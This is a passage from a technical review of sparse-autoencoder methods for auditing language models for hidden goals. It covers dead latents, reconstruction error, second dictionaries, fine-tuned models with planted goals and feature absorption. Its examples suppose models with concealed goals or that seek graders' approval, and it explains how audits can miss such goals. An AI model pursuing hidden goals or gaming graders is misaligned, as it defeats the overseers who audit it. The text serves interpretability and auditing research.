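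In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon greatly reduced this waste. Without any countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. Two changes brought the share down to 7% in a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4. The team started each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, and added a second loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to rebuild.

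Whether a dictionary of 16 million latents can hold the illustrative goal depends on how many of them are dead. If 7% are dead, about 15 million still work, which is comfortably enough. If 65% are dead, 5.6 million work, which is barely enough, and if 90% are dead, the remaining 1.6 million are too few.

A latent for a rare goal can also look dead when it isn't. The goal turns up in one conversation per 100 million tokens, so a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it. An auditor who removes latents that seem dead before reading the list would then probably remove the one for the goal. During training, a loss term that uses silent latents to reduce other errors might overwrite such a latent, though nobody seems to have tested this. It is safer to check latents that seem dead on a much larger sample first, or on text from the situations that worry the auditor.

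### What more width costs and what it buys

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves with width for GPT-4. Their fit has two terms, one that shrinks as the dictionary grows and one that doesn't. For 32 active latents per token, the formula works out at roughly

$$\text{FVU} \approx 1.49\,N^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

At 16 million latents, the first term is about 0.10, so two thirds of the remaining error would remain at any dictionary width. Ten times as many latents would lower the first term to about 0.07. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant term may come from noise or from structure in the activations that sparse directions don't represent well. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

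The computation needed to train a dictionary grows faster than its width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for the GPT-4 dictionaries to converge grew as about $N^{0.65}$, where $N$ is the width. Computation is roughly proportional to width times tokens, so a dictionary ten times as wide takes about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the computation. Each latent then gets less than half as many tokens to learn from. They note that this trend can't continue forever, because the training signal per latent would approach zero.

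Templeton and colleagues instead reasoned that if a dictionary has to see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the data needed for $N$ features grows in proportion to $N$. The two claims are compatible if reconstruction converges before the rarest latents do, which would fit what Koriagin and Ghosh found about sample size. The proportional rule is therefore safer to use for an audit. On average, the web-text version of the illustrative goal would appear in about 8 of the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Those tokens would probably all come from a single document, or there would be none.

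When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with that dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

### Why extra latents may not go to rare features

Some features may use many latents, whereas the frequency argument assumed that each needs only one. For example, if the model represents a quantity as a position on a circle, a dictionary can cover the circle with a few latents or with dozens that each cover a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. Adding a latent to a manifold that is often active lowers the loss a little on many tokens, which can reduce the total loss more than adding a latent for a rare feature.

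To see how bad this could get, they supposed that the $r$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

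It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this. Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds and saw the slow decline only when every point had the same strength. When strength varied as well, which they think is more realistic, adding more than about two latents per dimension made no difference. They think this is probably the best argument against the worry. If many latents were covering a single manifold, we would also expect a large share of a dictionary's latents to point in nearly the same direction, but this wasn't the case in dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. So manifolds could cause a dictionary to miss a rare goal, but this evidence suggests they are a less likely cause than the goal's low frequency.

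The extra latents in a wider dictionary can also represent narrower versions of concepts that a smaller one already covered. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest became eleven in the largest. But the wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, so the extra width added some new concepts too.

Rarity can also help a dictionary separate features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues mathematically derive the best solution of a standard SAE and conclude that it recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Otherwise some features come out too weak and some vanish. They propose giving less weight in the loss to activation dimensions that mix several features. Their result concerns how cleanly a dictionary can separate features, whereas the frequency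 argument concerns which features get a latent in the first place, so a rare goal might never get a latent even if it would separate cleanly with one.

### Why a goal that is seldom active may matter most

A goal that is rarely active might do little harm, so it is reasonable to ask why an auditor should use a dictionary large enough to include it.

A goal this rare can still matter, partly because models are used so widely. If users hold 10 million conversations a day with a model, the illustrative goal is active in 100 of them. If the model has access to a company's accounts in those conversations, or is advising an official on a territorial dispute, 100 a day could be a serious problem. The loss weighs a feature by $p\,a^2$, while an auditor cares about frequency times the harm done each time, and the two can rank goals very differently.

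Rare goals are also the ones that other methods miss. An auditor who reads 10,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of seeing the illustrative goal. A goal that affects every tenth answer, such as flattery, would show up in ordinary testing without a dictionary. So the dictionary would add most on goals that are rare in behaviour, but it is also weakest on those goals.

This argument is weaker if the model represents many opportunities that it doesn't take. The feature would then occur much more often than the behaviour, and the feature's frequency decides whether it gets a latent. Nobody knows how often models do this, so an auditor shouldn't count on it.

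### Specialised dictionaries for rare concepts

Making the concept more common in the dictionary's training text is an alternative to widening the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, search a large corpus for text similar to a small set of examples, called the seed, and then fine-tune an ordinary dictionary on what they find.

They compared several ways to search. One ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Another, dense retrieval, uses a language model to turn each text into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's. A further step can re-rank the results by how similar the dictionary's training signal is on each document and on the seed, which favours documents that would have a similar effect on its training. For physics, they expanded a seed of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens from a web collection and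 used these to fine-tune a dictionary with 16,384 latents for the small open model Gemma 2B.

They judged the dictionaries by how well the language model still predicted physics text when it ran on the rebuilt activations. All the specialised dictionaries did better than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection. Selecting the training text by dense retrieval worked better than selecting it by shared words, especially on physics text in a different format, and re-ranking helped a little more. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format, probably because the dictionary had learned the seed's style. To test coverage of rare concepts, they counted a word as covered if it was among the ten output words closest to some latent's direction. The dictionary trained on retrieved text covered noticeably more of the rare physics words,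 but this test measures vocabulary and gives little evidence about goals.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of tokens. They replace the average with

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$, $m$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $t$ is the "tilt". As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9. The average is 3, and the badly rebuilt token has a quarter of the weight in the next adjustment. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is about 7.6, and that token has 99.9% of the weight.

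On a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting slightly raised the average error but lowered the error on rare words. On physics text, specialised dictionaries with a larger tilt covered more of the rare words. Their labels also predicted latents' activity better than the baseline's labels did, while the labels of specialised dictionaries trained on the ordinary average did no better than the baseline's. However, more of the tilted dictionaries' latents were active on a broad range of text, which makes them less useful for targeted changes to the model.

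Tilting helps only with tokens that are in the batch. The illustrative goal occurs at 1 token in 5 million, so with batches of 4,096 tokens it would appear in at most one batch in 1,200. Tokens can also have a large loss because they are odd in ways unrelated to any goal. So tilting can't replace a good selection of text.

The most practical test used a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed using gender alone, and then tried to remove that shortcut by deleting latents. They scored each version by its lowest accuracy on any of four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses).

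| Classifier | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Before any change | 24.4% |
| After deleting latents of the general dictionaries | 76.0% |
| After deleting latents of the specialised dictionaries | 88.5% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 91.9% |

The search started from only five biographies and collected 8 million tokens for the specialised dictionaries. When Muhamed and colleagues cut the general dictionaries to an eighth of their width, the worst group's accuracy fell to 48.6%, compared with 78.8% for specialised dictionaries of the same width. This supports the idea that well-chosen text can make up for a smaller width. But at full width, when they retrained the classifier after the deletions, the two kinds were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

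They knew in advance that gender was the shortcut and used labelled data to choose which latents to delete. They also list the dependence on the seed as a limitation. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no examples, but could pick a seed for each situation in which a hidden goal would do serious harm, such as handling money or advising on elections, and train a small dictionary for each. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would need the illustrative goal to appear in about one retrieved conversation in 330. Its original rate was one in 100,000, so retrieval would have to make it about 300 times more common. That seems achievable if the seed is on the right subject. If it isn't, most of what the goal adds to the activations will end up in the reconstruction error.

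## Measuring and searching the reconstruction error

An auditor can compute the reconstruction error by subtraction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so a goal left in it is still accessible. But the error is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token, so the auditor needs to find where it matters and then interpret it.

### What the usual measures average away

The FVU gives the size of the error but not its effect on behaviour. To measure the effect, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the dictionary's layer, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare its predictions of the next token with the original ones. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the result in three ways:

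- **Increase in cross-entropy.** Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.
- **KL divergence.** This measures how far the model's whole list of next-token probabilities has moved. It is zero if nothing changed and is never negative.
- **Loss recovered.** This compares the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activations:

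$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Loss recovered usually looks good because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If cross-entropy is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the loss recovered is 97%, although the predictions are clearly worse.

For an audit, KL divergence is the safest of the three because it is positive for any change in the model's predictions. A hidden goal can make a model expect words that ordinary text doesn't contain, so a reconstruction that drops the goal may predict that text slightly better. Cross-entropy would then decrease on those tokens and offset damage elsewhere.

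KL divergence is still averaged over tokens, though. Suppose a goal acts on one token in 10,000, and the reconstruction removes it and shifts the predictions there by 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence), which is a very large shift. The average rises by only 0.0005 nats. The shared dictionaries in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) caused average shifts of 0.17 to 0.44 nats in the models they were trained on, so a rise of 0.0005 would be too small to notice.

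Weakly active latents also have little effect on the model's output. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, kept only the strongest fifth of the active latents on each token of Gemma 2 9B, the KL divergence stayed in the same order of magnitude as with all of them.

The FVU has a further problem, because a single direction can dominate it. Many language models produce a few huge activation values on certain tokens, which help to steer the model's attention. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

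$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the FVU is close to $(1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w$ is about 1/890. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, but some released dictionaries have the same problem. The FVU outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the reported FVU for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times for Qwen-Scope. After Delisle and Tan removed the tokens with extreme activations, as Qwen-Scope's developers had done in training, the Qwen-Scope ratio fell to about 1.03. For the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two FVUs were nearly equal.

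The dominant direction also makes it unreliable to rank latents by how much their removal damages predictions. In five of the ten models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and found that 43.5 to 48 of them, on average, had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. The mismatch arose because different runs had built the dominant direction from different latents. Subtracting the first component before training and adding it back afterwards fixes the problem. This cut the error in the remaining directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models. An auditor whose dictionary is already trained can instead exclude from the ranking the few latents that point partly along the dominant direction.

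People often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", but figures under that name aren't always comparable. Shi and colleagues point out that some measure unexplained activation variance, while others measure the share of traced influence between parts of the model that passes through the error.

### What the error seems to contain

Engels and colleagues asked whether the reconstruction error has any structure. They used released dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activation vectors, fitting linear regressions on 150,000 of them and testing on the rest.

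The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation vector $x$. It accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation, depending on the dictionary, and they summarise the result as over 90%. We would expect this if the error were a sum of features that the dictionary hadn't learned. Suppose two missing features have perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$ and always appear at strengths 3 and 4. The vector $a = 3y_1 + 4y_2$ then predicts the squared length exactly, since $a \cdot x$ is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ on a token with both features and $4^2 = 16$ on a token with only the second.

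The second regression predicted the error vector itself, by finding the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ comes closest to $e$. This splits the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, typically about half. $B$ appears to do more than correct for shrinkage, which made the reconstructions about 10% too short. If it only corrected for shrinkage, $Bx$ would point almost exactly along $x$, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

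Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

- features that the dictionary hasn't learned
- dense structure, such as noise or features that no single direction captures
- mistakes that the dictionary itself introduces, for example by giving a latent the wrong value

They think the linear part consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced mistakes. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. They also trained a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, against 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its labels predicted its latents' activity about 5 percentage points better. The difference is modest and doesn't rule out unlearned features in the nonlinear part.

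They also tested the method in a simulation where they knew the answer. They treated rebuilt vectors as real activations, deleted some latents and added noise. Noise imitating dense structure showed up in their estimate of dense structure (correlation 0.98), and noise imitating mistakes introduced by the dictionary showed up in the nonlinear part (0.90). The same test failed on sums of random directions, so the method depends on how features are arranged in real models.

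*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides some independent evidence. It trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text. On such text, they left a smaller error than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the general dictionaries' linearly predictable error contained clinical features they had never learned.

The nonlinear part of the error was hard to reduce. Engels and colleagues tried replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best latents on each token. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Predicting the error from the outputs of dictionaries on earlier parts of the model worked better, explaining 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

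This gives an auditor some reason to hope that a missing goal can be recovered, because a goal stored as a direction in the activations would most likely be in the linear part of the error. I would also search the rest of the error. The regression averages over tokens, and a goal active on one token in 10,000 would appear in about 15 of the 150,000 vectors used to fit it. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither part is harmless noise.

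### Whether the latents lose usable information

Squared error does not directly measure whether a property can still be predicted from the reconstruction, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Probes test this more directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on latents with probes on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. (This is one of the evaluations that Peng and colleagues cited against using dictionaries for known concepts.)

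They took the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. For the latent probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The competing methods were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. For each task, they selected a method on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that the test results could not influence the choice.

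The selection procedure chose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when latent probes weren't available. Latent probes didn't help when training examples were few, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. Latent probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token and on 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text, but the latter figure fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also draw on the whole text.

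A latent for the phrase "living room" identified it with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because the latent isn't active on the French phrase. An auditor who found a latent for a goal could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the goal is absent whenever the latent is inactive.

One result favoured the latents. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the majority vote more often than a probe trained on raw activations did, presumably because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors. Labels in an audit are often unreliable too, so a latent may sometimes work better than a probe there.

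The study doesn't show exactly where the information was lost, since 128 latents can miss information that the full reconstruction keeps. DeepMind's test on harmful prompts is more direct evidence of reconstruction loss, because probes on the fully reconstructed vectors also scored below probes on the original ones. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a mild advantage in probing.

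### Training a second dictionary on the error

Without labels, an auditor can train a second dictionary to reconstruct what the first one missed. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) did this for particular kinds of text in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They froze the first dictionary and trained the second to predict the error $e$ from the same activation vector $x$. Adding the two outputs gives the new reconstruction. Because the first dictionary doesn't change, any labels the auditor has already written for it stay valid.

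The second dictionary had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and saw a billion tokens of each kind of text. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Text | Variance explained by the first dictionary | With the second added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% |

Adding a second dictionary changed the variance explained on general text by less than 1%. When the whole first dictionary was instead fine-tuned on the debates, it explained 85% of the variance there, but the variance it explained on general text fell from 72% to 52%. But a second dictionary trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

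Some of the new latents had no real counterpart in the first dictionary. One was about hydrogen chemistry, and the closest latent in the first dictionary was about personal relationships. The new latents for the United Nations debates covered diplomatic terms and peacekeeping, which is close to what an auditor would want in the territorial-dispute example.

Rare features still compete for latents in the second dictionary, although most of the features that the first one captured have been removed. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 1,024 latents can capture features active on about one token in 1,000. The illustrative goal, active on 20 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation, would reach that rate if it appeared in one conversation in 20. An auditor therefore still has to choose text in which the goal is fairly common.

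A check that takes less compute can show whether a second dictionary is worth training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the error must satisfy if a dictionary is optimal for a given text. Roughly, no small change to a latent's activity should reduce the error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty. Dictionaries trained on web text violated these conditions on computer code, most clearly for latents that respond to blank space in code, so the error on code contained structure the dictionary could have learned. Passing the check doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while the latents are off.

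### Removing what other models share

A second dictionary trained on the error of the first will find whatever the first one missed, and most of that will have nothing to do with a hidden goal. Wu and Che propose subtracting what other models would represent on the same text, instead of the first dictionary's reconstruction, so that the second dictionary learns what is peculiar to the suspect model.

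The five-step audit used five open chat models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.

1. They trained one shared dictionary, the "reference feature atlas", on web text with four of the models as a panel. A single encoder reads all four models' activations at once and produces one list of 65,536 latents, from which a separate decoder rebuilds each model's activations. One atlas left out Mistral and another left out Qwen.
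2. They planted a goal in the left-out model by fine-tuning. The three goals were to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles (part of an ancient Earth-centred astronomy), and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster.
3. They had the panel read neutral text and fitted a linear map $D$ from the panel's latents $z$ to the suspect model's activations $h$. For Mistral this took 52,622 tokens.
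4. They computed the remainder $r = h - Dz$ on a few hundred of the suspect model's own transcripts, some showing the planted goal and some not, and trained a dictionary with 4,096 latents on it.
5. They sorted these latents by how much more active they were on the transcripts with the goal than on the others, and looked for the first one related to the goal.

They repeated this with three random seeds on each of the two models. A goal-related latent always came first, so the average rank over the three goals was 1.0 in all six runs. For Mistral but not Qwen, they also trained two alternatives for comparison. The first goal-related latent had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary dictionary trained on the suspect model alone, and 9 in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on the suspect model and Llama.

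The latents also causally affected the answers. When Wu and Che subtracted a combination of the top six directions while the model wrote its answers, the share showing the goal fell from 100% to 59% at strength 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Subtracting it only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64. They caution that such interventions can make answers generic, which would also stop them from showing the goal.

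### How far the atlas result carries over

Sorting the latents required transcripts with the goal and matched transcripts without it. An auditor who had these would hardly need a dictionary, because every answer to the test prompts displayed the goal openly. Reading one transcript about Lunaria Mousse would have been enough to identify the goal.

The comparison with the ordinary dictionary is also less clear than the ranks suggest, because the dictionary on the remainder was trained on the transcripts that displayed the goal. In one case these made up 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens. The alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, far more than a few hundred transcripts contain. A dictionary is much more likely to learn a rare feature from text where that feature appears often, so part of the improvement may come from the text and not from subtracting the panel. Training an ordinary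 dictionary on the same transcripts would separate the two effects.

The practical difference is also small, since an auditor who reads the top 30 latents would probably find the goal with any of the three methods. The top latents of the alternatives were about 10 times as active on the goal transcripts as on the others, compared with 8.5 times for the atlas method. The latents for a subtler goal might rank much lower, and a cleaner list would then be more useful.

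As Wu and Che acknowledge, goals that the whole panel shares will not appear in the remainder. Developers train chat models in similar ways, so the models could all have learned to seek their raters' approval. The shared dictionary would then represent that tendency, and the subtraction would remove it. The method is better suited to finding a goal introduced by one developer or by someone who tampered with one model. Comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself would similarly miss goals that both share.

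A second experiment is closer to a real audit, because nobody had planted anything. Wu and Che compared 96 political transcripts from Qwen with 96 neutral ones and found a group of latents in the remainder for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Subtracting their directions reduced the share of test answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%, and Qwen's refusal rate on political questions from 100% to 64%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed. The researchers had to choose politics as the subject, but they didn't have to know what Qwen would favour.

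Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to the panel of four Western-trained models, and stress that a different panel might have captured the same framing. The part of Qwen's activations that the panel misses is also large. When they replaced the activations with the part predicted from the panel, Qwen's predictions shifted by 1.25 nats on average, compared with 0.18 when Qwen belonged to the panel. Much of what the panel misses is probably ordinary difference between models.

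### A procedure for an audit

These methods fit together into a search that doesn't depend on knowing the goal.

1. **Measure by situation.** Collect the model's own replies in situations where a hidden goal would do harm, and an ordinary sample for comparison. For each situation, compute the FVU outside the first principal component and the average KL divergence. A situation that the dictionary rebuilds much worse than the ordinary sample deserves attention first.
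2. **Read the worst tokens.** List the tokens with the largest KL divergence in each situation and read the passages around them. Larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same passages as smaller ones, so a small one will do for this step. Many of the worst tokens will turn out to be odd formatting.
3. **Probe for concepts that matter.** Where labelled examples exist, train one probe on the real activations, one on the rebuilt ones and one on the error. If the first succeeds and the second does much worse, the dictionary has lost the concept. Success on the error alone proves less, because the reconstruction may contain the concept too.
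4. **Train a second dictionary on the error.** Do this for each worrying situation, with the first dictionary frozen, and check that ordinary text doesn't get worse. If comparable models or an earlier copy are available, train another dictionary on what they fail to predict. The results of Koriagin and colleagues suggest planning for hundreds of millions of tokens. Wu and Che needed far fewer, but their goals appeared in every relevant transcript.
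5. **Rank by situation and read far down the list.** Compare each situation with the ordinary sample, as in the Qwen experiment, since a contrast between transcripts with and without a goal assumes the answer. Training with a second random seed helps to decide what to read first. Many real features fail to recur between runs, so the auditor shouldn't discard the others.
6. **Steer with the promising latents.** Apply the change while the model is writing, and run unrelated prompts to check that it hasn't simply made the answers generic. If behaviour in the situation changes and the unrelated answers don't, add the hypothesis to the candidate set and test it on new prompts.

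## Features that split, absorb one another or merge

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation vector exactly and still leave a model's goal hard to identify from its latents. Many different sets of latents add up to the same vectors, and training favours a set with few active latents, whether or not a person could identify the goal from them. Searching the reconstruction error doesn't help in this case, because the error doesn't contain the goal.

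### One goal as many narrow latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues found. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data in ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64 and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

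A reader can join those three because they obviously belong together, but the pieces of a goal may not look related. Suppose a model seeks its users' approval, and a wide dictionary has 25 latents for this. One is active when the model praises an amateur poem, another when it softens criticism of someone's code, and another when it drops a claim after a user objects. Each would get a sensible label about poems, code or apologies, but none would mention approval.

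Ranking latents by how much their average activation rises after fine-tuning can miss a feature that has split. Suppose the average activation of a single approval latent would have risen by 0.05. If 25 latents share that increase equally, each rises by 0.002, and a cut-off like the top 1,000 that OpenAI's researchers used could exclude them all.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that when a feature splits, each specific latent's direction still contains the general one, since a comma, for example, is also a punctuation mark. If each narrow latent's direction is an equal mix of "approval" and a perpendicular component unique to that latent, any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an auditor can find latents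 that split from the same feature by comparing their directions, even when their labels seem unrelated.

### Absorption and the first-letter experiments

The general latent disappears in feature splitting, but in feature absorption it remains, with a label that looks right, and does not activate on some of the cases the label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption in *A is for Absorption* by studying which letter a word starts with, a question with a known answer.

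"A is for Absorption" prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word. It fitted a linear probe for each letter to the activation vectors at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. It then found the latent closest to each probe in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary's latents matched the probes' accuracy.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most true cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, for variants of "short", activated instead.

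The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main latent normally is, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent carried the information that the word starts with S.

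To measure how often this happens, they took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter was active. On each word, they estimated how much deleting each active latent would hurt the model's answer. They counted an absorption if one latent had a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

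They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents together absorb the feature or the main latent is only weakly active. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. For a dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49, so another latent had absorbed the letter in about half of the words that the probe classified correctly. The rate for goals could be quite different, because words often have their own latents that can absorb a letter, while a goal may have fewer narrow cases with their own latents. But the cause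 is general, as a small calculation shows.

### Why sparsity favours a latent with a hole

Suppose "seeks approval" is active on 10% of tokens and "seeks a grader's approval" on 2%, always within the 10%. Call the approval direction $f_1$ and the direction for what is special about graders $f_2$, and let both have strength 1 and be perpendicular. The activation vector is then $f_1$ on 8% of tokens and $f_1 + f_2$ on 2%. Two latents can rebuild these vectors exactly in two ways:

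| Tokens | Share | Separate latents: general, grader | Absorption: general, grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, no grader | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Approval from a grader | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average number active | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With separate latents, the general latent writes $f_1$ and the grader latent writes $f_2$. With absorption, the grader latent writes $f_1 + f_2$ by itself, and the general latent's encoder direction becomes $f_1 - f_2$, so its activation on a grader token is $1 - 1 = 0$. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption uses a sixth fewer active latents, so training favours a general latent that is inactive exactly when a grader is present.

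Chanin and colleagues prove this for any such pair. If the two features occur together on a share $p_{11}$ of tokens and the general one occurs alone on $p_{10}$, the sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the cost. If each latent's direction must have length 1, as is usual, the absorbing latent needs a value of about 1.41 and the total is 0.108, which is still less than 0.12.

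Absorption can happen even when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur alone 5% of the time, the general feature's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone. When they varied the general feature's strength, its latent dropped to 0.22 at normal strength and to zero at three quarters of normal strength.

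In the toy case, an auditor who read the passages for the general latent would think the model likes to please its users. If they then checked the latent on transcripts from graded tasks, they would find it inactive and might conclude that the model doesn't seek approval there. Setting the latent to zero on those transcripts would change nothing, because it is already zero. Steering by subtracting its direction, $f_1$, would still work, because that direction is present on the grader tokens even though the latent is inactive.

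Filtering out low-level latents could also remove the latent that carries the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues had another model discard latents it judged low-level or syntactic before showing the rest to their investigating model. In the first-letter experiments, the absorbing latents were often tied to a single word. A latent that responds to the word "rubric" and also carries the approval direction would probably look like a word detector and be discarded.

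### Merging in dictionaries that are too narrow

If the dictionary has room for only one of the two features, it can't use absorption. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that it instead mixes some of the missing feature into the latent it has.

In the toy case, a single latent that points exactly along $f_1$ fails to reconstruct $f_2$ on 2% of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.020. Tilting the latent slightly towards $f_2$ worsens the reconstruction on the 8% of tokens without a grader but improves it on the 2% with one. The best mix is about 0.24 parts $f_2$ to one part $f_1$, which lowers the error to 0.015. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on two features with the same ratio of frequencies, it learned about a quarter of the rarer feature. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because the latent is active on the same tokens either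 way.

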